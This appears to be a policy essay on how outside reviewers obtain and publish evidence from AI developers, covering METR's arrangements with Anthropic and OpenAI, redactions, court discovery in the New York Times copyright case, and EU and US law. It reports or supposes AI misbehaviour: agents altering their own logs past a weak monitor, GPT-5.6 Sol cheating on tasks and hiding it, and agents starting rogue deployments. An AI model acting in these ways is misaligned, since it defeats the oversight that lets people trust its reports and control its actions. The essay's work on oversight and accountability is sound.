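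The reviewer should also keep the private report as it was before the negotiation. If the reviewer publishes the report's hash, a regulator or court that later obtains the report can confirm that nobody has changed it.

### Detail, evidence and conclusions

Redactions can remove a detail, the evidence for a finding, or the conclusion itself. Suppose a private report contains this passage:

> The agent altered its own logs in 12 of 500 runs on cluster B7. The company's monitor caught two of the 12. The monitor is too weak for agents that can edit training code.

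| Removed | Public version | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | The agent altered its own logs in 12 of 500 runs. The company's monitor caught two of the 12. The monitor is too weak for agents that can edit training code. | The name of the cluster |
| Evidence | The agent sometimes altered its own logs. The monitor is too weak for agents that can edit training code. | How often it happened and how often the monitor failed |
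| Conclusion | The agent altered its own logs in 12 of 500 runs. The company's monitor caught two of the 12. | The reviewer's judgment of the monitor |

A specialist could reconstruct the missing conclusion from the figures in the last row, but without those figures, even a specialist would have to trust the conclusion.

According to Sato, OpenAI's redactions to METR's report on GPT-5 included the wording of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI.

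Anthropic redacted evidence on a larger scale in November 2026, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions.

Outsiders rarely learn about a missing conclusion. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one case that came to light because METR had read the private version of a developer's report. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded a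 factor of two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Although the numbers barely differ, the public wording excluded a possibility that the private version left open, that Anthropic had already passed a factor of two.

### The Frontier Risk Report

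METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring.

METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. The companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, but METR sent them a draft as a courtesy a week before the planned publication date. In response to their comments, METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information.

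METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements that required it to submit certain reports for approval. Covering four developers in one report probably made the change easier to accept, since each company risks less than it would in a report devoted to its own failings.

#### Silent withdrawal

Each company could also leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. Suppose agents at four companies break their limits in 1%, 2%, 3% and 14% of runs, an average of 5%. If the company with the worst result withdraws, the average falls to 2%, and every figure in the published report is still correct.

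METR names four participants, but readers would not know if a fifth company had started and withdrawn. Letting companies withdraw without being named may have been necessary to get any of them to join an unprecedented process, and METR says its need for good relationships with companies influenced the decision to offer this option. A later agreement could keep the option but have the reviewer publish how many companies started and how many finished. Readers would then know if a result was missing, though in a group this small they might guess which company had withdrawn.

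#### What METR left out or softened

In its redaction summary statement for the report, METR says the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes otherwise. METR says it noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgment. Several interesting pieces of supporting material were removed without a note.

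METR also challenged redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

Dropping a weak claim is normal editing, but it creates bias if equally weak claims favorable to a company stay in. METR doesn't say whether it applied the same test to those. The lack of comparisons is a more definite problem, because a legislator who wants to know which of four companies has the weakest monitoring won't find out from a report written to avoid that question. METR stands by its conclusions but also says that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

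### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR criticises those arguments in its reviews instead of building a separate case. The terms and the amount of secret evidence both changed considerably between October 2025 and November 2026.

#### October 2025 to May 2026

METR first reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and received both the redacted and unredacted drafts. Anthropic relied mainly on information it was making public, plus a small amount of text it planned to remove, and METR commented on whether the removals were appropriate. For example, Anthropic told METR how far it had scaled up computing power between models. This let METR check a step that the public had to accept, because the similarity of new models to old ones was an important part of Anthropic's argument. METR's questions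 also helped Anthropic notice miscommunication among its staff about how training might make the models' reasoning harder to monitor.

For its next review, of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR again read the unredacted text and counted five of its passages as non-public evidence. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR published two reviews in March 2026, one of the version it received on February 11 and one of the March 3 version, with an appendix on the differences. METR recommended the first review to readers because it covered the version METR first received.

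Other reviewers should follow METR in publishing their criticisms of a developer's original argument, even if the developer fixes it before publication. If they publish only a review of the corrected text, the public never learns what was wrong with the original. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It also found several supporting claims weak, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

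METR (2026) again published an original and an updated review that May, this time of Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic's report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but METR points out that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey on the use of its models. Anthropic summarised the results in the report, and METR had seen some of the evidence through other work with the company. METR did not review whether leaving the evidence out was appropriate.

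A developer can make no redactions and still keep most of its evidence private if that evidence was never in the draft. A reviewer that agrees to comment on redactions should also ask to comment on the evidence that the developer only summarises.

#### The autumn of 2026

Anthropic could redact any part of the October 20 review or veto its publication. The review covered only the section on misalignment in the August risk report. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text, though they made minor changes in response to its feedback. They expected different terms in future.

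Five days earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced that a METR team would get employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Evaluators would see material that Anthropic considered too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, and would share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

METR published two documents under the new arrangement on November 5. One was the assessment from which Anthropic removed so much evidence. The other was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it read the private version of the August report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

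Anthropic could redact any non-public information from both. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. In the longer assessment, METR used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they removed.

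This assessment involved much deeper work than the earlier reviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees, spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR did the work unpaid and used its free access to Anthropic's models mostly for data analysis.

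METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, the rate of improvement increased 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

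Readers can discuss those figures, but benchmark scores can't show what caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. An outsider checking that guess would want internal data on staff, computing power and AI use, which is the sort of information Anthropic doesn't want competitors to see.

#### More access and more redactions

Anthropic's redactions grew from a small amount of text in October 2025 to a majority of the most informative evidence in November 2026. METR saw far more in 2026, so there was more sensitive material to redact, and the increase doesn't mean that the company became more secretive. Ranking the two reports by the length of their redaction lists would wrongly favour the shallower 2025 report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists the scope and transparency of redactions among the changes to the company's safety policy since the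 previous report.

The other clear improvement is that METR was free to describe what it couldn't publish. But readers can't interpret the evidence for themselves from a description. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in September that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible for this reason. Outsiders will generally have to trust that a reviewer isn't lying, but they shouldn't have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions. Publishing the evidence lets outsiders tell competent reviewers from overly friendly ones. It also lets scientists outside AI companies, who stand to gain much less from faster progress, join the discussion of safety standards.

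Cotra adds that AI companies mainly learn about each other's safety practices from public documents, since sharing them privately is legally and socially difficult. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra and Anthropic agree that competitors learn from what is published, but the effect depends on the information. Knowing how Anthropic monitors its agents would help a competitor become safer, while knowing which experiments succeeded would help it develop AI faster. The assessment of AI research contained a lot of information that could speed up competitors, so Anthropic's reason for redacting it is plausible, though it would be a poor reason for redacting a report on monitoring.

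To reduce the reliance on METR's judgment, a second reviewer could read the evidence that was redacted, under its own NDA, and publish whether it reached the same conclusion. This would reveal the secrets to a few more people, but not to competitors.

### OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published summary. METR and OpenAI informally understood that this review would check for confidential information and intellectual property, and would not interfere with METR's safety conclusions. METR says it did not change any conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result. It could also freely publish any part of the evaluation that relied only on information that had since become public.

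OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. For instance, METR relied partly on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI when it judged that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. If those scores were private, OpenAI could have blocked that judgment. METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

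OpenAI approved some unwelcome findings for publication. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, and it sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. OpenAI's approval is some evidence that it kept to the understanding. But METR's main conclusion was reassuring, so it is unclear what OpenAI would have done with an alarming one.

The cheating also shows how much editing can change the impression that findings give. METR tried to estimate the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable and published both, along with a third estimate that left out the cheating attempts. A company could mislead readers by accurately quoting only the lower figure to make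 its model look safe, or only the higher one to make it look capable.

An informal understanding also depends on the people who reached it, and a new legal team could enforce the contract as written. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the previous November included the same notice about the NDA and OpenAI's approval, so the formal terms appear not to have changed in seven months. If OpenAI intends to check only for secrets, it would lose little by saying so in the contract.

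### The terms for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5

METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic under an unpaid agreement and published its summary on September 1. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text, which Anthropic included in the model's system card. A reviewer can ignore comments, but has to argue for its own wording if the company edits the text directly. METR could still refuse a change it considered wrong because the final text needed its approval.

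The evidence came largely from Anthropic and included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own, with access to the model's reasoning for ten business days. The EU's code of practice treats twice that long as appropriate for most evaluations.

Three weeks later, METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5. METR lists this unpaid evaluation, dated September 22, as a partnership, but that label doesn't show whether Anthropic could edit, redact or veto the text. The Mythos 5.1 terms are the closest comparison, but Anthropic's agreements with METR varied too much that autumn to assume the same terms applied.

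| Publication | Developer's power over the text | What METR told readers about its use |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redact or anonymise its own information, or withdraw before approving any; no approval of the whole | Noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approve the text; legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information | No change to conclusions, takeaways or tone |
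| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Review and edit the text | METR wrote the first draft and signed off on the last |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions, minor changes |
| AI research assessment, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Most of the key evidence redacted, with a table of what was missing |

The table needs separate columns for Anthropic's power to redact and its use of that power, because a broader power did not mean more redactions. Anthropic had a complete veto over the October review but chose not to use it, so readers lost no evidence to redaction. In November, it had a narrower right to redact and used it to remove most of the key evidence.

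### The investigation of Anthropic's agent incidents

On September 9, 2026, two weeks after the Hugging Face report, it was announced that METR would also investigate incidents involving Anthropic's agents. METR promised to publish the terms of its access. Its list of updates included no findings as of November 23. On December 5, its home page featured the Hugging Face report and the assessment of AI research at Anthropic, but nothing on these incidents. The list omits some of METR's other work, so a missing entry is weak evidence on its own, but METR would have little reason to keep a finished investigation of this importance off its home page.

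METR set out a general approach to transparency on October 14 and applied it to both November documents. Under this approach, METR may disclose whether a company used its redaction rights and whether the findings depended on what was removed. This is the closest thing to published terms, but it is unclear whether the same terms govern the investigation of the incidents.

Three months is not long for such work, and METR had warned in July that a full investigation could take months. But outsiders can't tell a slow investigation from an abandoned or blocked one. An announcement should therefore include a date by which the reviewer will either publish findings or explain why it hasn't, and the developer should agree to this at the start. Otherwise a developer could gain credit for inviting an investigation that never produces a report.

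### What a published review should disclose

The reader of a review needs to know its scope, the access behind it, who paid, what the developer could do to the text, what it removed, and which requests it refused. A page of plain statements is enough. For an invented review of log tampering, it might read:

> We examined whether the company's coding agents altered their own logs in June 2027. We did not examine other agents or how the company trained them. Two of us spent nine days on the company's premises. We picked 500 transcripts at random from a list of 41,000 and read them with their raw chains of thought. We could not run the model. We took no money, but the company gave us free use of a model for our analysis, worth about $30,000. The company could remove trade secrets and personal data from this report, but it could not block the report or change our conclusions. It removed the names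 of its systems and asked us to paraphrase four quotations. It also removed the number of cases its monitor caught, which was important to our conclusion that the monitor is too weak. We asked for transcripts from May, and the company said it had no time to prepare them. We also asked to interview two engineers and received no answer.

Two recent METR publications begin by disclosing the terms of the review. The October review opens with its scope and access, and the Mythos 5.1 summary opens by stating that METR was not paid and that Anthropic had a right to edit. METR's policy is also to disclose in its reports any conflicts of interest it could not resolve. Reports should disclose free use of models as payment, even if the reviewer doesn't consider it a conflict, because a reviewer may come to depend on it.

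Unmet data requests are the easiest item to forget, and a summary of redactions doesn't cover them. A statement that the company removed nothing important can be true even if the company never handed over the important records. The Hugging Face report did better because it disclosed that the investigators had asked for broader data and that OpenAI had at first chosen to continue without it. A refusal may have an innocent explanation, such as a lack of staff to export the files, so the statement should include the developer's reason for readers to judge.

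Developers often reprint a reviewer's conclusions in their system cards, where far more people may read them than on the reviewer's own site. The contract should therefore require the developer to print the whole disclosure statement next to any findings it reproduces, and to link to the statement wherever it quotes only a single sentence.

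## Obtaining records when the developer does not agree

So far, every arrangement has needed the developer's consent. Without it, an outsider can ask a court to order the developer to hand over records, rely on a regulator with the power to demand them, or create new records by testing the public product.

| Route | Who gets the records | Secrecy | What may become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | The other side's lawyers and experts | A judge's order | Evidence in open court or public filings |
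| EU AI Act | The European Commission and experts it appoints | A legal duty of confidentiality | Findings that reveal no protected information |
| EU Digital Services Act | Researchers approved by a national regulator | Security and confidentiality conditions | The results, which the researchers must publish |
| California's SB 53 | State officials, who get reports instead of transcripts | Exemption from public-records requests | Redacted safety documents and anonymised totals |
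| Testing without permission | The tester | None, but the developer's terms of use apply | Anything the tester is willing to risk publishing |

### The copyright case against OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. Other newspapers and many authors brought similar cases, and a federal court in New York now handles them together. Before an American trial, each side must give the other relevant evidence in a stage called discovery. The publishers asked for ChatGPT conversations to see whether the chatbot reproduces their articles.

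The case is about copyright, but OpenAI fought hard to withhold records that a safety reviewer would often want too. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rules on disputes over evidence, and District Judge Sidney Stein hears objections to those rulings.

| Date | What OpenAI had to do | What the publishers were to receive |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Keep conversations it would otherwise delete | Nothing |
| August 2025 | Count keywords in samples of conversations | The counts |
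| November 2025 | Produce 20 million de-identified conversations | The conversations |
| March 2026 | Produce 88 million more | The conversations, after talks on de-identification |

#### The preservation order

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. In its later answers, OpenAI didn't say whether it would do so without a court order. On May 13, Wang ordered the company to preserve all the output it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

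OpenAI (2025) compared the preservation order to stopping every Gmail user from deleting emails in case some of them had copied an article. It pointed out that, by the publishers' estimate, only 0.006% of the data might be relevant. It offered instead to preserve the conversations of particular users if the publishers had evidence against those users. Stein left the order in place in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users delete conversations because they may be infringing copyright.

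The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving data from accounts linked to website domains that the publishers had identified.

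For over four months, people who had nothing to do with the case could not have their conversations permanently deleted, and the publishers still had not seen any of those conversations. A safety reviewer who fears that evidence will disappear should make a narrower request, such as for every transcript from the models and dates involved in an incident. The request has to come early because a later order cannot recover a deleted transcript.

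#### The keyword counts

The next question was whether the deleted conversations differed from the ones OpenAI normally keeps. In its *Proposed Order Re* (2025), submitted in June, OpenAI suggested drawing two random samples of five million rows each, one from all conversations in a month and the other only from those it would normally have kept. OpenAI would search users' prompts for the publishers' names, their web domains and the word "paywall", then give the publishers' outside lawyers a table of counts.

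OpenAI and the news publishers agreed on a sampling plan in August. Whitford (2025) reported in *OpenAI, news outlets get green light to proceed with chat sampling plan* that the publishers would receive counts they could not connect to a particular conversation or user.

OpenAI's June design had a statistical weakness, because the first sample mixed deleted conversations with ordinary ones. Suppose users delete 10% of conversations, and a keyword appears in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary conversations but 2 of every 10,000 deleted ones. The expected counts are

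$$5{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 500$$

for the ordinary sample and

$$5{,}000{,}000 \times (0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.1 \times 0.0002) = 550$$

for the mixed one. Chance alone would produce a gap of up to about 60 in 95% of such comparisons, so a gap of 50 would prove nothing, even though the keyword is twice as common in deleted conversations. A sample of only deleted conversations would contain about 1,000 hits against 500, an unmistakable difference. A reviewer who suspects that missing records differ from the rest should compare the two groups directly.

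#### The 20 million conversations

The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked the court for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business, education and API customers (those who connect their own software to OpenAI's models). OpenAI gave the publishers a list of conversations with details such as dates, and the publishers picked the sample from it. This is a useful precedent for safety reviews because the developer didn't choose the records.

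In October 2025, OpenAI and the publishers disagreed over what the publishers would receive. The publishers wanted the whole sample, while OpenAI wanted to search it and hand over only the conversations connected to the publishers' work. On November 7, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. A later order gave the authors' side the same conversations. Stein upheld these decisions on January 5, 2026.

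### Why the privacy arguments failed

OpenAI's main argument was that de-identification leaves a lot of private information in place. The company's software removes names, contact details and identifying numbers, but OpenAI (2025) said it was not designed to remove a user's trading strategy, medical details or confidential source code. OpenAI also pointed out that in 2006 AOL released search queries from 650,000 supposedly anonymous users, and reporters from the Times identified one of them.

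OpenAI was right that de-identification has limits, and more recent experiments with AI agents confirm it. But Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards that the judges credited: a sample of 20 million conversations instead of tens of billions, de-identification, and a court order restricting use of the evidence. The court order matters most when a conversation can still identify someone, because it limits who will read it.

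OpenAI also argued that the users had no part in the case and no chance to object. It cited *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, in which an appeals court stopped the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped calls because the lower court had not weighed the privacy of hundreds of innocent people. Stein found that case different because investigators had recorded the calls secretly, and perhaps illegally, whereas ChatGPT's users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI (*OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, National Law Review, 2026).

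That distinction between a chatbot and a wiretap is sound, but it is a weak answer to the users, because someone who tells ChatGPT about an illness has chosen to tell OpenAI, not a newspaper's lawyers. Wang had also earlier let the Times withhold records of its own staff's use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI fairly complained that none of the orders explained why people outside the case deserved less protection.

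Finally, OpenAI argued that a less intrusive method would work. The two sides would agree on search terms, and OpenAI would also look for text that matched the publishers' articles. It would produce the conversations it found and use classifiers to describe the rest. The publishers estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant, which would be only 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million.

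Stein replied that no authority required the court to choose the least burdensome method. Wang had also found the other conversations relevant. OpenAI's defence relies partly on people using ChatGPT for many purposes unrelated to the publishers' work, so the publishers were entitled to examine those uses themselves. Data Privacy and Security Insider adds that when one side controls the search tools, the other may be unable to check whether the results are complete. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had that problem with the 285 transcripts that OpenAI's staff picked.

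A safety reviewer can use the same reasoning in negotiations. If a developer defends its chatbot by describing how it usually behaves, the reviewer needs to see a sample of that behaviour as well as the failures. However, the ruling gives the reviewer no right to the records, because discovery is available only to the parties in a lawsuit.

### The 88 million older conversations

On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of conversations, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) described the sets as recently discovered. *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that they dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. Conversations from after the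 filter was introduced would show how well it worked, but not what the model did without it.

The order, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026), required the two sides to discuss how to de-identify the new sets in light of the earlier rulings on the 20 million. Wang also found that the witness who testified on OpenAI's behalf was not properly prepared. Separately, she found that a pattern of objections, and the witness's resulting answers, had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning.

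The publishers had been requesting conversations since May 2024, and a judge could enforce their requests, yet these sets became known only almost two years later. A reviewer with six days on a developer's premises is in a much weaker position. Before agreeing on a sample, the reviewer should at least ask for a written list of every system that stores interaction data, including archives and data from discontinued products.

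### Protective orders

A protective order is a court order that limits who may see evidence and what they may do with it. The two sides usually draft it together, and the judge approves it. It resembles an NDA, but a judge can punish violations and can overrule a party that marks too much as secret.

The *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (2025) shows how this worked in the newspapers' cases in March 2025. Material marked "attorneys' eyes only" could go to a side's outside lawyers, to experts who had signed an undertaking, and to court staff. Each side could also name up to five of its own lawyers, provided their roles didn't allow them to use the material for competitive or editorial decisions. Reporters at the Times therefore couldn't search the evidence for stories. A stricter level, for deals with third parties, also excluded the company's own lawyers. The terms may have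 changed since, because in July 2025 Wang (2025), in *Authors Guild v. OpenAI Inc*, told the parties to file a revised order if they resolved a dispute.

OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes access controls that the company added for the 20 million conversations to stop the Times from copying or printing data that isn't directly relevant to the case.

These restrictions would seriously obstruct a safety review. Suppose an expert working for the publishers notices that ChatGPT repeatedly encouraged users to stop taking their medication. The expert couldn't simply publish the finding, and the lawyers might never use it in court because it has little to do with copyright. An outside safety researcher couldn't check it without being hired for the case. The public would learn of it only if someone put it in an open filing or the judge relaxed the order.

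#### Inspection under a court's rules

The same litigation produced detailed rules for inspecting Microsoft's confidential training data, which would work equally well for agent transcripts. Under the *Stipulation and Order Re* (2025) on training data inspection, the publishers' lawyers and experts read the data on a secured laptop in a locked room and could not bring phones or cameras. They could run automated searches overnight, and Microsoft could not unreasonably refuse their requests to install their own software.

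The inspectors could write down statistics and file names but could not copy the data. Microsoft could watch them only from outside the room, and only to prevent copying. It also had to provide an unmonitored room nearby where the inspectors could talk. If they wanted a printed extract for a court filing, Microsoft had seven business days to supply it or object. The two sides then had three business days to discuss an objection before the publishers could take it to the judge.

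These rules protect the data without revealing much about what the inspectors are looking for. They also set deadlines and provide a neutral person to decide disputes. A safety reviewer could copy almost all of them into a contract, with an independent arbitrator in place of the judge.

Reviewers who use a developer's equipment should back up their own work, because work can be lost even in a court case. In 2024, during the Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, a change to a machine that OpenAI had provided wiped the folder structure from a drive where the Times's team had stored its search results. OpenAI says the Times had asked for the change and was using the drive incorrectly, and that no original data was lost, but the team still had to repeat its searches.

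The Times also wanted to inspect the models by sending them prompts. Best of AI's *OpenAI accused of trying to profit off AI model inspection in court* (2024), a summary of an Ars Technica article, reports that OpenAI capped the number of free queries and wanted to charge retail prices for more. Like a refusal, such a cap limits the evidence, because detecting rare behaviour takes many queries. Any order or contract that grants access to a model should therefore specify how many queries it includes and who pays for them.

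### Regulators in the European Union

A regulator can demand records without suing. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 91, it can demand the documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. That wording is broad enough to cover transcripts, although the article doesn't mention them.

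If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts to do this and demand access through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

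Article 78 requires the Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. They may request only what they strictly need, must keep it secure, and must delete it when they no longer need it. An expert appointed this way could see records that the developer would not have shared voluntarily, but would have no general right to publish them. The deletion rule makes it harder to recheck the evidence years later.

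#### The code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but Meta refused. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories promise to use qualified independent evaluators before release, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find a suitable evaluator.

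Signatories promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable public version of the model, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators for their tests or publications if the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. It also can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

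The 30-day limit is much better than the open-ended approval right in OpenAI's supplier contracts, but it applies to access to models. The code gives evaluators no comparable access to stored user conversations or to the transcripts of agents inside the company. The developer also selects the evaluators, using criteria it publishes.

#### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act comes closer to a right to deployment data. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. Researchers can apply to a national regulator for non-public data to study systemic risks, such as harm to minors or public health. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show they can keep the data secure.

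The company may ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness, but it must propose another way to provide the data. To get access, researchers must commit to publishing their results free of charge, whereas under many NDAs reviewers have to ask for permission to publish.

Article 40 can help with ChatGPT only if the Commission has designated the service. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million average monthly users in the EU, well above the threshold. But the obligations start only after designation, which the Commission was then still assessing. Before preparing an application, researchers should check whether ChatGPT is on the Commission's current list of designated services and how much of it the designation covers. A designation limited to search might exclude the long personal conversations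 that matter most to a mental-health review. Article 40 would in any case be of little use for studying agents that a developer runs only inside the company.

### Law, promises and proposals in the United States

#### State laws already passed

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that includes how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

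Officials therefore receive the developer's account of events instead of the transcripts. Incident reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public-records law, although from 2027 the office must publish anonymised totals each year. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as possible and keep the unredacted information for five years. A reviewer could ask for the same rule in a contract.

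New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The Illinois measure SB 315 requires yearly outside audits from 2028, which comes closer to giving an independent person access to evidence.

#### Legal protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 also protects some people who disclose confidential records. A developer may not use a contract or policy to stop a covered employee from reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report.

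The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It might not cover an engineer who happens to see an alarming transcript, and it doesn't cover an outside reviewer who isn't an employee. The law also doesn't protect someone who gives the transcript to a newspaper.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a federal law, gives contractors and consultants immunity from trade-secret claims if they confidentially disclose a secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But a model can be dangerous without its developer breaking any law, and the immunity doesn't expressly rule out a claim for breach of an NDA.

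European law gives outside reviewers more protection. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors as well as employees, and no agreement can waive its protection. Like the American federal law, though, it protects reports of unlawful conduct, so a reviewer worried about a lawful but dangerous practice still needs the contractual reporting right described earlier.

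#### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

Companies could sign contracts with their auditors a month before the standards exist. Under a voluntary commitment, the contract largely determines whether an auditor can read agent transcripts or publish a critical report. Auditors should therefore insist on permission to publish the contract's terms and on a clause that reopens them for negotiation once the standards appear.

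#### Bills before Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, giving the developer a strong reason to supply the evidence the regulator wants. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

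The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Of the three bills, it would probably give outsiders the best view of internal agents, because evaluators on the premises can notice records that nobody would have thought to request. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Any of these bills would also need clear rules on what the evaluators may tell the public. Otherwise, the government might have the evidence while everyone else still relies on summaries.

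### Testing public products without permission

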